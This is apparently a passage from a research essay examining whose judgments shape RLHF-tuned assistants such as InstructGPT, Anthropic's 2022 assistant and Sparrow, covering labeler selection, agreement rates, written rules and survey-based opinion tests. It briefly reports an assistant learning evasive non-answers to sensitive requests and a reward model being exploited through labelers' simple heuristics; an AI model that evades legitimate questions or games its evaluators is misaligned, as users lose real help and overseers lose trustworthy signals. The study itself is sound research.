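About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers reviewed only these workers, looking at how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a few workers for very poor data but didn't filter anyone by agreement, which OpenAI had tested when hiring labelers for InstructGPT.

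When asked in one sample exchange whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model answered that it had no personal opinion, then described US law and American public opinion. Bai and colleagues thought the focus on the United States was likely a result of training in English by US-based crowdworkers.

Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes its target broadly in places, including the heading "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits". Its explanation of reward is more exact. A high reward predicts that people will prefer the model "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", which may not be true of users in Lagos or Jakarta.

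### Rules that researchers wrote

DeepMind's researchers gave raters much less freedom to decide what harm is. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, an agent that answers questions in conversation. They changed Anthropic's three words to "helpful, correct, and harmless" and broke these goals into 23 rules, which included bans on making threats, offering medical advice and building a relationship with the user. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and reported whether it had.

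The authors wrote the rules themselves, and their list of contributions names the six people who worked on them. One was Laura Weidinger, the lead author of a survey of language-model harms on which they based many of the rules. Another was Iason Gabriel, who had argued in 2020 for aligning AI with moral principles. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the rule on conspiracy theories drew on Wikipedia's page about them. The authors based most of the helpfulness rules on what they saw the original model do badly.

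Glaese and colleagues described these rules as a representative set for testing the method and said the set would need "substantial expansion and refinement" before real use. They hoped that rules would eventually let users and affected groups help decide how an agent should speak, but for this first set they had consulted only published research and experts.

Some of the rules go against what a user may want. A lonely person might like an agent that acts as a friend, and someone who can't afford a doctor might want medical advice. The researchers forbade the agent from acting as a friend because people may rely too much on a system that seems human. They were protecting what they took to be users' interests rather than trying to satisfy users' preferences.

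Raters' own tastes still mattered, because in another task they simply picked the best of several responses. The training reward combined the two kinds of judgment:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The preference score came from the raters' free choices, and the rule score came from their reports of broken rules. Since the formula adds the two scores, an answer that raters strongly liked could in principle get a good reward despite breaking a rule. In the preference task, a model also wrote the user's side of the conversation, so there was no real user whose wishes the raters could interpret.

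OpenAI's WebGPT researchers gave labelers criteria instead of rules (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). They instructed labelers to rate how trustworthy each source was and how well it supported each claim, then choose the more useful answer. For that choice, labelers used their best judgment but roughly followed a ranked list. Its first item was whether the answer contained unsupported information, and its second was whether it answered the question. During InstructGPT's training, by contrast, helpfulness came first.

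Nearly all of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. Nakano and colleagues wrote that people go there for original, simplified explanations, "but these were not criteria we wanted answers to be judged on". They therefore knew that their standard differed from what the askers wanted. They had a practical reason for choosing it, since labelers can check a claim against a source much more reliably than they can judge whether it is true. But they called some of their decisions, such as how to rate sources, "difficult judgment calls" and did not expect everyone to agree.

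### How much did people disagree?

Sparrow's raters chose among three answers and the other raters chose between two, so the last column corrects agreement for chance in the same way as for the summarization papers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries (2020) | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 0.54 |
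| WebGPT | Researcher and labeler | 74% | about 0.48 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 0.26 |
| Sparrow | Two raters | 67% | about 0.5 |

Anthropic's figure, 63% agreement between its researchers and its workers, is by far the lowest. It is sometimes misreported. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), for example, gives it as the rate at which Anthropic's annotators agreed among themselves. The researchers measured it on about 320 comparisons after collecting the data, and called it "poor". But they had left workers to apply their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless", and the low rate may just show that the workers did so.

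Part of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers was probably carelessness or chance. The largest reward model, trained on many workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if some of the disagreement was random, because a reward model averages out individual mistakes. The rest could still be a real difference in standards. To separate random error from different standards, the researchers would have needed several workers to judge the same comparisons, and they reported no agreement rate among workers.

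Anthropic's researchers also discarded some of what workers reported about the strength of their preferences. They left out every comparison in which a worker marked the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference counted no more than a moderate one.

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written. The model picked the intended answer 86% of the time. Another team had reported that people averaged 75%, so Bai and colleagues wrote that their model was "in a sense" well above human accuracy. This claim treats anyone who disagreed with the researchers' answers as mistaken. That is fair when a person prefers an answer with a factual error, such as the one in the test set that gives the wrong number of votes in the US Electoral College, but less fair when the question is how much caution a request deserves.

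DeepMind's researchers tested whether narrower wording reduces disagreement. Raters judged 1,078 conversations, with two people independently checking each conversation against each rule. Some rules named specific harms, and one general rule forbade any statement "that could be considered harmful". The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 for the combined judgments on the specific rules and 0.37 for the general rule, evidently because raters interpreted "harmful" differently when given only that word.

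Higher agreement doesn't show that the specific rules capture harm better. At least 19 of the conversations in which people probed the general rule contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. Agreement also stayed low on the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions, remarks that show bias indirectly.

Even the people who wrote the rules could find them hard to apply. Glaese and colleagues printed an edited discussion in which four of them considered how Sparrow answered a user looking for a boyfriend. One thought Sparrow had assumed that the user was a woman, another corrected this, and a third objected to Sparrow's remark that it is "clearly not a male". They concluded that Sparrow hadn't broken the rule they were discussing but might have broken a different one.

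### Did undefined words remove the researchers' influence?

Anthropic's crowdworkers had real influence over individual comparisons, and the 63% agreement rate is some evidence of this. But the researchers chose helpfulness and harmlessness as the qualities to compare. They did not ask workers which answer was funnier, more loyal to their religion or better for their country. The researchers also picked the workers, and their preference for varied, sophisticated conversation could have favoured educated people with time to write. The workers were not a random or representative group, so they could not speak for a wider public in Coyne's sense.

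The interface also affected what the model learned. In red-teaming, workers chose the more harmful response, and training treated the other one as better. The researchers chose this setup partly because it suited a separate project on harmful behaviour. But the conversations got worse as they went on, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The model learned what to avoid, but not how to deal with such requests constructively, which Bai and colleagues compared to acting as a "hostage negotiator". When asked "How do we get rid of homeless people?", it replied that it didn't understand the question. A worker might have preferred an answer about housing, but the model could learn to be evasive even if no worker liked evasive answers.

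The researchers had the most influence when they combined the two sets of labels. Bai and colleagues found that by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, they could train a model that avoids sensitive subjects almost entirely or one that nearly always engages with them, even if the crowdworkers and their opinions stayed the same. The balance mattered less for larger reward models, which could learn both aims at once, but the researchers still expected some conflict between the two to remain.

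People outside the project also influenced the reward models. Before training the models on crowdworkers' choices, Anthropic's researchers trained them on rankings from public websites, including how users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, voted on answers. Those users did not know their votes would help define a good assistant.

Eight months later, the main method in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness with feedback from an AI, and used human feedback only for helpfulness.

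### Which target can outsiders check?

Loose guidelines make a target hard to describe afterwards. Nobody can say exactly what "harmless" meant to Anthropic's 20 or so main workers, who may each have understood it differently. Nakano and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in one evaluation of WebGPT. They worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answer to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. But the researchers trusted this result less than their main one, partly because short instructions made it "harder to know what criteria are being used".

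A written rule is much easier to dispute. Someone who thinks Sparrow should befriend lonely people, or give medical advice where doctors are scarce, can find the rule that forbids it and argue for a change. Raters judged each rule separately, so the developer can respond without starting again. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that it can reweight the rules after collecting the data. If Anthropic had wanted a different meaning of "harmless", it would probably have needed new labels.

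Sparrow's rules describe only part of its target. The preference score depended on which answers raters liked best, and all the raters were UK residents with English as their first language and a university degree. They first practised on five to ten tasks that the researchers had written, with explanations of the correct answers. The researchers then used data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. They designed the checks to have clear answers, so the checks probably removed more confused raters than dissenting ones.

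Publishing the labels also lets outsiders check a target. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness ones, and OpenAI released comparisons from WebGPT. Readers can search the data for patterns in what people chose, though they can't tell why people chose it. Anthropic's release partly makes up for its loose guidelines.

Both teams thought other people should eventually have more say. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not settle how deployed models ought to behave. They criticised the existing arrangement, in which private companies decide "in an opaque manner" and financially interested parties hold the power. They speculatively suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce a shared set of comparisons, under a governance structure that gave more of society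 a voice. DeepMind's researchers wanted users and affected groups to help write the rules. They cautioned that participation is "not a panacea" and that developers could use the same method to enforce harmful rules, so it matters who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them.

The DeepMind proposal would be easier to carry out in public. A citizens' panel could read and amend 23 rules in an afternoon, but it could not review 160,000 comparisons and would have to trust whoever chose the raters. The panel would still need to allow for harms its rules left out, since DeepMind's raters found some that its researchers had not listed.

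## Do trained models reflect the people the papers named?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT mostly to the preferences of their labelers and themselves. If so, the opinions in the model's answers should resemble those people's opinions. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI never published its labelers' or researchers' views on politics, religion or family life. Outside researchers have instead compared models with groups whose opinions are on record, or trained their own small models under controlled conditions.

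### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans, on topics from abortion to automation. They put the questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using the score

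alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the list of options needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and the model always answers "a fair amount", one step lower. With four options, the alignment on that question is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The untuned models, trained only on internet text, most closely reflected people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic faith. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models leaned towards liberal, well-off, well-educated and non-religious people. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the untuned ones, so tuning does not always have this effect.

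| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

The models shifted towards liberals only relative to other groups. The most heavily tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals less well than davinci did (0.721 against 0.774), but its match with everyone else had fallen even more. The match fell because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no large group of Democrats reaches. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that such training pushes a model almost to "embody caricatures"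 of the groups it leans towards.

### Do these groups resemble InstructGPT's labelers?

Santurkar and colleagues thought the groups matched the labelers OpenAI had described, who were mostly young and college-educated. But they said in a footnote that they couldn't conclude their method reveals who the labelers were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

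The match is even weaker than the footnote suggests. Of the traits that stood out in the tuned models, only education can be compared with the labelers', since OpenAI gave no figures for their income, politics or religion. The tuned models matched people over 65 poorly, and almost no labelers were that old, but the labelers' ages may not explain the poor match, because the untuned models also matched older people poorly and had no labelers.

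Nationality is a bigger problem, because Pew surveys Americans, who made up only 17% of the labelers answering OpenAI's questionnaire. Another 22% were from Bangladesh, where about nine in ten people are Muslim, yet Muslims were among the groups that the tuned models did not favour. American Muslims may think differently from Bangladeshi contractors, so this doesn't rule out the labelers' influence. But a model's resemblance to educated American liberals is weak evidence about whether it learned the opinions of educated Filipinos or Bangladeshis.

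The timing doesn't fit well either. The oldest tuned model in the table, text-davinci-001, dates from about the time of the InstructGPT paper and was closest to moderates and people with low incomes, though by tiny margins. The lean toward liberals and people with high incomes appeared in later models, which OpenAI built on a newer base model and trained with labelers it did not describe.

### Newer models

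Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after tuning. They used policy questions from a US election survey of 60,000 voters and placed models and voters on one scale, where negative scores were on the Democratic side. Before tuning, three models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) were mostly near the centre. On the 2022 survey, tuning moved them left by 2.9, 1.0 and 3.4 points. The tuned models scored around −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for self-described strong Democrats.

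The three developers are based in Abu Dhabi, California and Hangzhou, and they probably did not share a pool of labelers. Their models shifted in the same direction, which therefore suggests a common cause other than the labelers' backgrounds, such as similar ideas of a good answer or training on text from other companies' chatbots. The tuning also included imitation of sample answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of people's choices between outputs.

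Tuning also made the models' political positions more uniform. The untuned models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter does, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. This resembles the caricature effect reported in 2023.

Such results depend heavily on the method. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with members of Congress instead of voters, most looked moderate on the main partisan scale. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its untuned version picked whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, cites a 2024 finding that models' survey answers can become statistically random after a correction for the position of the options. But Santurkar and colleagues had found that their results held up when they reordered the options.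 The three models that Aldahoul's team kept gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time.

Reward models offer more direct evidence of labelers' opinions because they learn from the labels themselves. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put Pew questions to seven openly available reward models and found them closest to people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the opposite of the 2023 result for tuned chatbots. This may be partly an artefact of how Elle converted the rewards for each option into probabilities. If a reward model scores the options almost equally, the probabilities will be almost equal too, and the model will come out closest to whichever group is most divided, whatever it has learned. The same could be true of the untuned models of 2023.

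*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models were closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. The labelers could have caused this, but so could the mix of languages on the internet.

### Three explanations for a match

A tuned model's opinions could match those of some group for at least three reasons. The labelers may have held those opinions and rewarded them. The researchers' guidelines may have led even labelers with other views to choose answers that fit those opinions, for example by telling them to mark down insults to minorities. Or the model may have learned the opinions from internet text before any labeler saw its output. A mismatch is just as ambiguous, since guidelines or pretraining could have overridden the labelers' views.

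Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the design tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a finished model against survey groups) | Nothing | None of the three on its own |
| The base model | The labels and the training method | Pretraining |
| The labelers | The base model, the guidelines and the outputs | Labelers' own views |
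| The guidelines | The base model and the labelers | Researchers' influence |
| The stage at which researchers test the model | The base model | Pretraining against all later training |

**Pretraining.** Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In an earlier pair from another developer, which also shared the same training data, the top answers were "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

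The gap narrowed with more labels and had mostly closed by about 100,000 comparisons. But when Christian and colleagues added a third base model, Qwen, it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Anthropic's 2022 assistant was trained on about 160,000 comparisons, so its labelers may have shaped some of its values more than pretraining did, but not others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model's family, whichever preference data they were trained on.

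In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how labelers' own views affect trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, using the same definitions and the same pool of answers. They then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar.

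These effects are real but modest. The researchers' technical decision to train on every rating, instead of only the majority's, lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the effect of switching between women's and men's ratings. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure that DeepMind's researchers used for Sparrow, were only 0.33 to 0.44.

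Labelers' opinions can have a much larger effect if the training data are full of them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They trained three models on mixtures of these answers that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic, and did the same for pairs of groups that differed in education or religion. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models favoured whichever side had more answers in the training data, by more than that side's share. They also leaned the same way on questions outside the training set, though less strongly.

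Ordinary preference data contain far fewer opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions about contested topics such as immigration to test Llama and Qwen models throughout training. The models learned most of their positions in the first stage, by imitating sample answers. For example, imitating real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, raised one model's rate of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Later training on a standard set of comparisons usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side. But with the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, this later training raised support for action on climate change by 20 points.

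If InstructGPT learned in the same way, its labelers may have influenced its opinions more through the sample answers they wrote than through their rankings. The finding also means that developers can pass on another company's choices without knowing it, because a model that imitates GPT-3.5's answers picks up some of the preferences that OpenAI's labelers and researchers gave GPT-3.5.

To isolate the effect of the researchers' guidelines, a developer could randomly split a group of labelers in two, give each half different guidelines, and train a model on each half's labels. Repeating this with a second group of labelers would show whether the guidelines or the people made more difference. InstructGPT's data can't separate these effects, because all its labelers worked for the same researchers, who had chosen them partly for agreeing with their own judgments.

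*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with a driving game. Two of its co-authors, Knox and Stone, had built TAMER. People compared short clips of a vehicle that earned points for coins and for reaching a goal. They could judge a clip by the points scored in it or by how good the driving decisions were, and these standards sometimes conflict. For example, one car might take a wasteful detour to pick up a coin while another heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it when the clip ends.

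The researchers could get people to follow either standard closely by showing them the relevant calculation for each clip or by training them in the standard. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some standards and in some settings. Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a new game, perhaps because they were tired. People's recorded preferences changed even though the game's points system, and so its goal, stayed the same throughout.

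Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted that these standards mostly coincide when people judge single chatbot answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of OpenAI's or Anthropic's guidelines. But it shows that training and wording can change labels substantially.

### How much of a label is anyone's preference?

Labels can pass on the labelers' views or the researchers' guidelines only if they follow a consistent standard. Buyl and colleagues tested this on two public sets of safety comparisons, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness data from 2022. They took 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured in each pair. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs and otherwise either agreed or favoured neither answer.

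When the principles agreed on which answer was better, Anthropic's crowdworkers still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. In the second dataset, from Peking University, the figure was 14.4%. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong for Anthropic's workers, because they had never seen these principles and Anthropic had told them to use their own idea of harm. GPT-4o also decided what each principle required, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that this takes discretion too. The 28.9% therefore combines carelessness, honest disagreement and GPT-4o's errors.

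In the same study, Buyl and colleagues followed the labelers' priorities through training. When principles conflicted, Anthropic's workers most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom with being helpful or obedient. Two reward models trained on their labels ranked the principles similarly, putting 14% and 21% of pairs in the opposite order from the workers. The language models trained with those reward models put 71% and 44% of pairs in the opposite order, compared with 69% and 39% before that training, so it had not brought them closer to the workers' priorities. The researchers measured this by asking the models to choose between answers, and the models might have followed the workers more closely when writing their own. Still, showing that a reward model reflects its labelers is not enough to show that the finished chatbot does.

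Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether every labeler has a stable preference to pass on. In one of their two datasets, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in more technical language.

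If such inconsistencies were random, they would tend to cancel out across many raters. They didn't, because the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. This is why removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's introduction gives 13.2 points as the effect of removing these raters, but in the results it is the gap between the less and more consistent halves. Dropping one half would move the average by about half as much.)

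A consistency filter may simply favour strict people, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent raters' verdicts are therefore not necessarily the true ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic and ideological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer could not avoid inconsistent ratings by recruiting different groups.

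### Does the labeler's identity matter for routine tasks?

Most chatbot requests are not about abortion or immigration. If someone wants a working recipe or a correct translation, people of very different backgrounds will usually prefer the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. Labelers held out from InstructGPT's training also preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as its training labelers did.

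Other research supports this reply even for subjective tasks. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites work by Deng and colleagues, who gave a model information about individual annotators as well as the text they had judged. For annotators it had not seen before, the model predicted no better than one that used the text alone. The modest group effects that Ali and colleagues found also support the reply.

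The reply is weaker for contested subjects. In the study of gender-related prompts, raters scored the same answer differently in 85.3% of cases. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes cases where one rater chose "agree" and another chose "strongly agree", but the low agreement within each group shows that many of the differences were real. Developers also choose which prompts to collect labels on, so they partly decide how often such disagreements affect training.

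Where the reply holds and labelers are nearly interchangeable on most prompts, their age and education are unlikely to explain why tuned models lean towards educated liberals, although that is the most popular explanation of the 2023 survey results. The guidelines, the sample answers and text copied from other chatbots are then more plausible causes, and researchers or developers choose all three.

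## How candid were the papers about their target?

Tests on finished models can't show whose preferences shaped them, so readers depend on what the researchers disclosed. Four questions help to judge the disclosures in six of the main papers:

- Do the authors name the people whose judgments trained the model, including any part they played themselves?
- Do they do so in the title, abstract or introduction, where most readers look?
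- Does their description of the target match the procedure?
- Do their general claims stay within the group they named?

The answers in the table refer to the preprints, and some of them are close calls.

| Paper | Names the people? | Where most readers look? | Matches the procedure? | General claims stay within the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes: contractors, and the authors for some tasks | Partly: only "non-expert" humans in the abstract | Mostly, but the authors taught the backflip | Partly: "our values" has no stated owner |
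| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Yes: Scale AI's labelers, with examples from the authors | Yes: "our human labelers" in the abstract | Yes, including where labelers and authors differed | Mostly |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Yes: "our judgments" | Partly: labelers in the introduction, the researchers' standard only later | Yes | Partly: "a real quality difference" |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, in the most detail | Partly: yes in the introduction, but "user intent" in the abstract | Yes in Section 5.2, no in the abstract | Partly: "more helpful to users" |
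| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Partly: crowdworkers, with less on the researchers' share | Yes: in the introduction | Mostly | No: "Alignment with Human Values" |
| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | Yes: raters and the people who wrote the rules | Yes: "our rules" in the abstract | Mostly, though raters' free choices also counted | Mostly |

All six teams identified the people who gave the labels. They differed in where in the paper this appeared and in how broad their other claims were.

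### Abstracts and method sections

The title of the 2020 summarization paper refers only to "human feedback", and its abstract describes training a model "to optimize for human preferences". A reader who stopped there would expect summaries that suit people in general. Stiennon and colleagues give the standard as "our judgments" only in the method section. None of the other five papers states its operative target as briefly and exactly. The title isn't false, since researchers and labelers are human, but it doesn't specify which humans set the standard.

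The contrast is sharper in the InstructGPT paper. In the abstract, Ouyang and colleagues complain that large models are "not aligned with their users", then report that outputs from a small InstructGPT model "are preferred to" GPT-3's. They don't mention there that it was labelers who preferred them, so a reader may well assume it was users. The introduction corrects this in one sentence, and the full discussion, in Section 5.2, comes more than fifteen pages in.

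The paper's section on evaluation explains how labelers came to stand in for users. The researchers start with the aim of following users' intentions and adopt "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a practical version of it. Because the intention behind a prompt can be unclear, they rely on labelers' judgment and make labelers' preference ratings their main metric. Each step is reasonable, but the abstract uses language about users to describe a score that came from labelers.

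Even an abstract has room to indicate whose judgment was used. Ziegler and colleagues claim in their abstract that their model performs very well "according to our human labelers", and add that it may be exploiting those labelers' reliance on "simple heuristics". Glaese and colleagues' abstract gives the rate at which Sparrow broke "our rules", and the word "our" is enough to show that a particular group set the standard.

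The abstract of the 2017 paper could mislead in a smaller way. Christiano and colleagues say there that they explore goals defined by "(non-expert) human preferences" and that they trained novel behaviours "with about an hour of human time". They supplied that hour themselves, as they state later in the paper, but most readers of the abstract would assume that non-experts did.

### When the researchers' judgment stands in for quality

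Two teams made general claims that their evidence could support only by the teams' own standards. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had checked whether their labelers' preferences "reflect a real quality difference", partly by monitoring how often labelers agreed with researchers. But agreement with researchers is evidence of real quality only if one trusts their taste.

Bai and colleagues wanted to test their reward model against "some independent standard" of helpful and harmless behaviour. They used comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written for an earlier paper, so the standard was independent of the crowdworkers but not of Anthropic. They took the model's good result as confirmation that it had learned "the desired lessons" from the crowdworkers' data.

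The same paper uses the broadest wording of the six in its heading about "Alignment with Human Values". The points under that heading mostly concern test scores, programming, summarization and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They are evidence that this kind of training need not make a large model less capable, a common worry at the time, but they have no bearing on whether the values were those of humans in general or of about twenty prolific crowdworkers.

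### What reason does a label give?

Coyne suggests judging whether a procedure suits its stated purpose by asking what reason a developer has to accept a label it disagrees with. The answer depends on the labeler's role.

If labelers extend the researchers' judgment, the developer has no reason to follow a label the researchers disagree with, because the label was a prediction of what they would have said, and they know that better than the labelers do. If labelers provide evidence, ignoring them would be irrational, because their answers bear on whether something is true or on what a community thinks. If labelers hold authority, the developer has a reason to act on their decision even while believing it is mistaken, much as a government abides by the rulings of an independent agency it created.

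A single contractor has no such authority over an AI company. Coyne argues that a group of labelers could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by them. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

The table sets out the procedure that suits each role, with Coyne's own examples of questions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
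|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the researchers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the researchers' answers, or against each other | Majority choice, with dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | By agreement among labelers | Majority choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions |
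| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Not by agreement | By a fair rule, which may be majority vote |

The last column matters because a majority vote can remove errors or destroy information. Suppose three labelers independently answer a factual question about a drug's dosage, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right

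0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time, so voting improves the data. Now suppose that the question is whether people in a town find a joke offensive, and 70% of a sample do. The 70–30 split is the fact the developer wanted to learn. If it records only the majority's answer, it loses the split, and the reward model learns that the joke is simply offensive. With authority, a majority vote could still be appropriate, but for another reason: people often accept it as a fair way to settle a dispute, even when they lose.

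Coyne also considers whether one procedure can combine these roles. Authority can't be combined with extension, because labelers whom a company selects for agreeing with it are no longer independent of it. Authority can be combined with evidence, as in a jury, whose verdict has force both because jurors try to find the truth and because the court picked them at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, since labelers can't follow two standards at once, unless the researchers themselves want the model to follow an outside standard, such as a community's idea of what is offensive. They should then choose labelers who understand the community, whether or not those labelers agree with the researchers.

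### Does Coyne's classification fit the papers?

Coyne classifies the papers on GPT-2, summarization and InstructGPT as extension, and those on Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow as evidence. He classifies none of the six as authority. One of his examples of authority is "jury learning", a method in which the person deploying a classifier decides which groups' labels should determine its output, and in what proportions.

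The 2020 summarization paper fits its category almost perfectly. InstructGPT fits less neatly, because Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. This looks like Coyne's exception, in which researchers want the model to follow someone else's wishes. On that reading, they should have hired people who were good at understanding customers, but their screening mostly measured how much labelers agreed with the researchers.

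Coyne finds some inconsistency in that screening. He thinks the researchers treated candidates as sources of evidence when they tested them on sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they understood. He is right about the question on groups, but the researchers scored the sensitive speech test against their own labels, as extension requires.

Anthropic's crowdworkers are the hardest case to judge. Bai and colleagues gave them loose guidelines, which could mean that the researchers trusted the workers' judgment or that writing detailed guidelines and checking labels was too much work. The researchers gave both reasons. They hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" and, in the same passage, hoped that the data would give a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They spot-checked workers' writing because this was "simpler and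 more intuitive for us to perform".

These motives are compatible, since people can rely on a source of evidence partly because it is cheap. The researchers' reaction when workers disagreed with them is a better guide. If the labels were evidence about what is helpful, frequent disagreement should have made the researchers at least slightly less sure of their own view. Instead, they treated their own judgment as the standard by calling the agreement rate "poor", which is closer to extension.

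The workers' judgments also had little chance to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", which depends on many independent judgments of the same thing. The researchers don't report having several workers judge the same set of comparisons. They also didn't expect workers to check facts much, and they noticed that workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

In their discussion, Bai and colleagues write that they allowed "crowdworkers' common-sense to define" good behaviour. The workers were not a representative sample and Anthropic had not agreed to be bound by them, so they had less authority than the word "define" suggests. Most likely, the researchers needed plausible preferences to test a training method and didn't much mind whose they were. The word "evidence" describes the researchers' hopes for the labels more accurately than their use of them.

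Another of Coyne's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. He writes that Anthropic's researchers diluted workers' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. In their section on data collection, Bai and colleagues give other purposes for the channel, namely ensuring fair pay and letting workers report problems.

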